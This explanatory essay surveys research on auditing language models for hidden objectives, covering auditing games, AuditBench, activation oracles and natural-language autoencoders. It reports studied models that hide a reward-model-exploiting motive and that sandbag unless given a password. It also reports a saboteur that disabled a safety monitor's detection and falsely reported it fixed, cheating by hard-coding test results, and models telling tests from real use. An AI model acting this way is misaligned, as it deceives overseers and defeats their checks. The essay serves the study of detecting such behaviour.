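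Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known of these auditing games in 2025. Their target was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and one hidden motive behind them all. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model was exploiting what it had read about reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this motive. The model first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models. It then learned to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

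"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" describes an exercise in which four teams tried to find a hidden objective that had been trained into a language model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. These results don't show how much the weights helped, because the three successful teams could also search the training data for the invented study used to instil the objective.

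*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later replaced the human teams with AI agents. Some agents had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into a few components that researchers can try to name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the target's own data, but failed with one whose data lacked the documents about the study. The autoencoder may therefore have worked largely as an indirect way to search the training data.

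Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model that hides an ability is harder to catch. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as piling up double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It could read the models' answers, vary the prompts and look for signs of deception in the activations. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

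The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked genuine. The second team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer restored its full performance. But such training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team's final score was two out of five. Taylor and colleagues still recommend that developers use this kind of training, since it can remove undetected sandbagging.

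Open misbehaviour is easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to evade audits. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of them made its detection functions return empty lists and reported that the problem was fixed. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher, given two hours, correctly identified all three saboteurs and two harmless models. The agent's own summaries and average scores singled out only one saboteur. It had flagged individual conversations with the other two, but their average scores did not stand out because the harmless models also misbehaved in various ways.

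These games involved few models, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when the agent could only converse with the target model. This rose to 58 per cent when a second AI model also wrote varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that only ran the target model.

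The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It succeeded in 51 per cent of runs on average with the easiest models to audit, which had been trained on documents describing their behaviour. It succeeded in 22 per cent with the hardest, which had been trained on conversations showing the behaviour and then given a stricter kind of training against confessing. Documents may make an auditor's task easier because they give the model a description of the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. The same is true of the model that had read about the Oxford study. If training shapes a behaviour without ever describing it, the model may contain no description for an auditor to find.

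Clues were also easier to find than to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed components related to the format of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model by 2026, might do better.

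### Putting activations into words

Researchers have tried to make such clues easier to use by training language models to describe activations in ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions in which another model's activations replaced some of the words. The million or so training examples had known answers, such as the instructions the other model had received or the words that came next.

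They then tried the oracles on models with secrets, including twenty trained to give hints about a word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. The researchers could score these answers easily because they knew the word, but other answers are harder to judge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as anyone with the text could. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the prompts and replies didn't reveal the word.

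Oracles answer questions, so an inspector has to know what to ask. The natural-language autoencoder (NLA) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed needs no question. It consists of two altered copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the other tries to turn the text back into the activation. Training rewards them for getting close to the original:

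```
score = 1 - (squared error of the reconstruction)
            / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)
```

Both errors are averages over many activations. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the copies on summaries written by Claude and penalised them for drifting from that style. The explanations still contain invented details. One quoted "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a prompt about a rhyme, but the prompt contained nothing like it. Broad themes are right more often than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations for several neighbouring words.

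*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. A library's shelf number can likewise identify a book without describing what is in it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this on a published NLA for a Qwen model by changing one claim at a time. Only about 2 per cent of the specific claims made a detectable difference to the reconstruction when changed. Dingeto regards that figure as a lower bound, because the test misses many claims that matter.

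In small artificial cases, Dingeto also found that the two copies developed private codes, which were false statements that the second copy relied on but an independently trained one could not use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in the Claude NLAs. For example, translating the explanations into French barely lowered the score.

Interventions are a better check than reconstruction. After Claude Opus 4.6 read a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it", an explanation suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. Claude then stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes, though some lines were garbled. The explanation evidently described something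 that influences the rhyme.

Explanations can also lead to verifiable facts. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

NLAs have also raised doubts about audits that rely on running a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations indicated Claude knew it was being tested on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding test, compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The rate of such explanations tended to fall when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use, but point out that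 it could be a response to artificial wording rather than a belief about being tested. Either way, a model that can tell tests from real use could behave differently once it is in use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI auditors in a new round of the game with the Oxford study. Without access to the training data, these auditors found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, while auditors with other tools found it in less than 3 per cent. The invented study's name sometimes appeared in the explanations, although the study wasn't in the text used to train the NLA. But the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held traces of the study. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to read. When NLAs were trained on a later layer, some of the model's habits appeared in their explanations, but reward models did not.

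In other tests, NLAs worked on models they hadn't been trained for. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes twelve models that had learned to conceal a word. The output of NLAs built for the original models and applied unchanged included the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions in the text.

It has proved harder to learn from activations why a model gave a certain answer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked whether explanations could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Reading more layers and rewarding true claims improved several other abilities, but not this one. Longer training didn't help either and made some other results worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar failure. An AI model had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change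 another model's behaviour, and it did no better with NLAs or other activation tools than with the transcript alone. This seriously limits a search for hidden behaviour, where the inspector wants to know what a model would do in circumstances that haven't arisen.

### What inspection can assure

Researchers disagree about how much this work can achieve. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the long-term aim to a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to deceive. He wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027, before AI systems became too powerful for people to remain ignorant of how they work.

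The Alignment Research Center also has an ambitious goal, but thinks researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Networks with a few hundred weights should probably become easy to understand before anyone can understand a model with billions. The Center describes its own approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'", since people needn't be able to follow its explanations.

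Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that the search for complete mechanisms is misguided. They saw little reason to expect a large neural network to reduce to a few simple parts, since brains and weather systems don't. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out most of what the network does. They preferred to start from broad patterns in a model's activations and work downwards.

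Neel Nanda, who led the work on the network that adds on a circle, had also come to doubt that interpretability would reliably expose a deceptive model. Nanda had the same doubt about tests that only observe behaviour, and recommended using both within a larger set of safeguards. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had shifted from complete reverse engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress.

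The mistranslated training data supports Nanda's case for partial findings, because the explanations were useful despite being incomplete and partly inaccurate. Ruling out hidden behaviour requires much more. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden motive, and that an audit finds it in 15 of them and never raises a false alarm. Of the 985 models that pass, 85 still have the motive, so passing reduces the chance that a model has it from 10 per cent to 8.6 per cent. If the audit found 90 of the 100, passing would reduce that chance to about 1 per cent. Repeating a weak audit can help. Ten independent attempts, each with a 15 per cent chance of success, would have an 80 per cent chance of producing at least one correct report, but the inspector would still have to recognise which reports were correct.

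Researchers can measure such detection rates only on behaviours that somebody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour planted through narrow extra training may leave clearer traces than one that emerges gradually. An attacker might use cryptography to build a back door that no practical test could trigger. The Alignment Research Center's strict standard is meant for such cases, but its researchers have not yet met it, even on their network of 432 weights.
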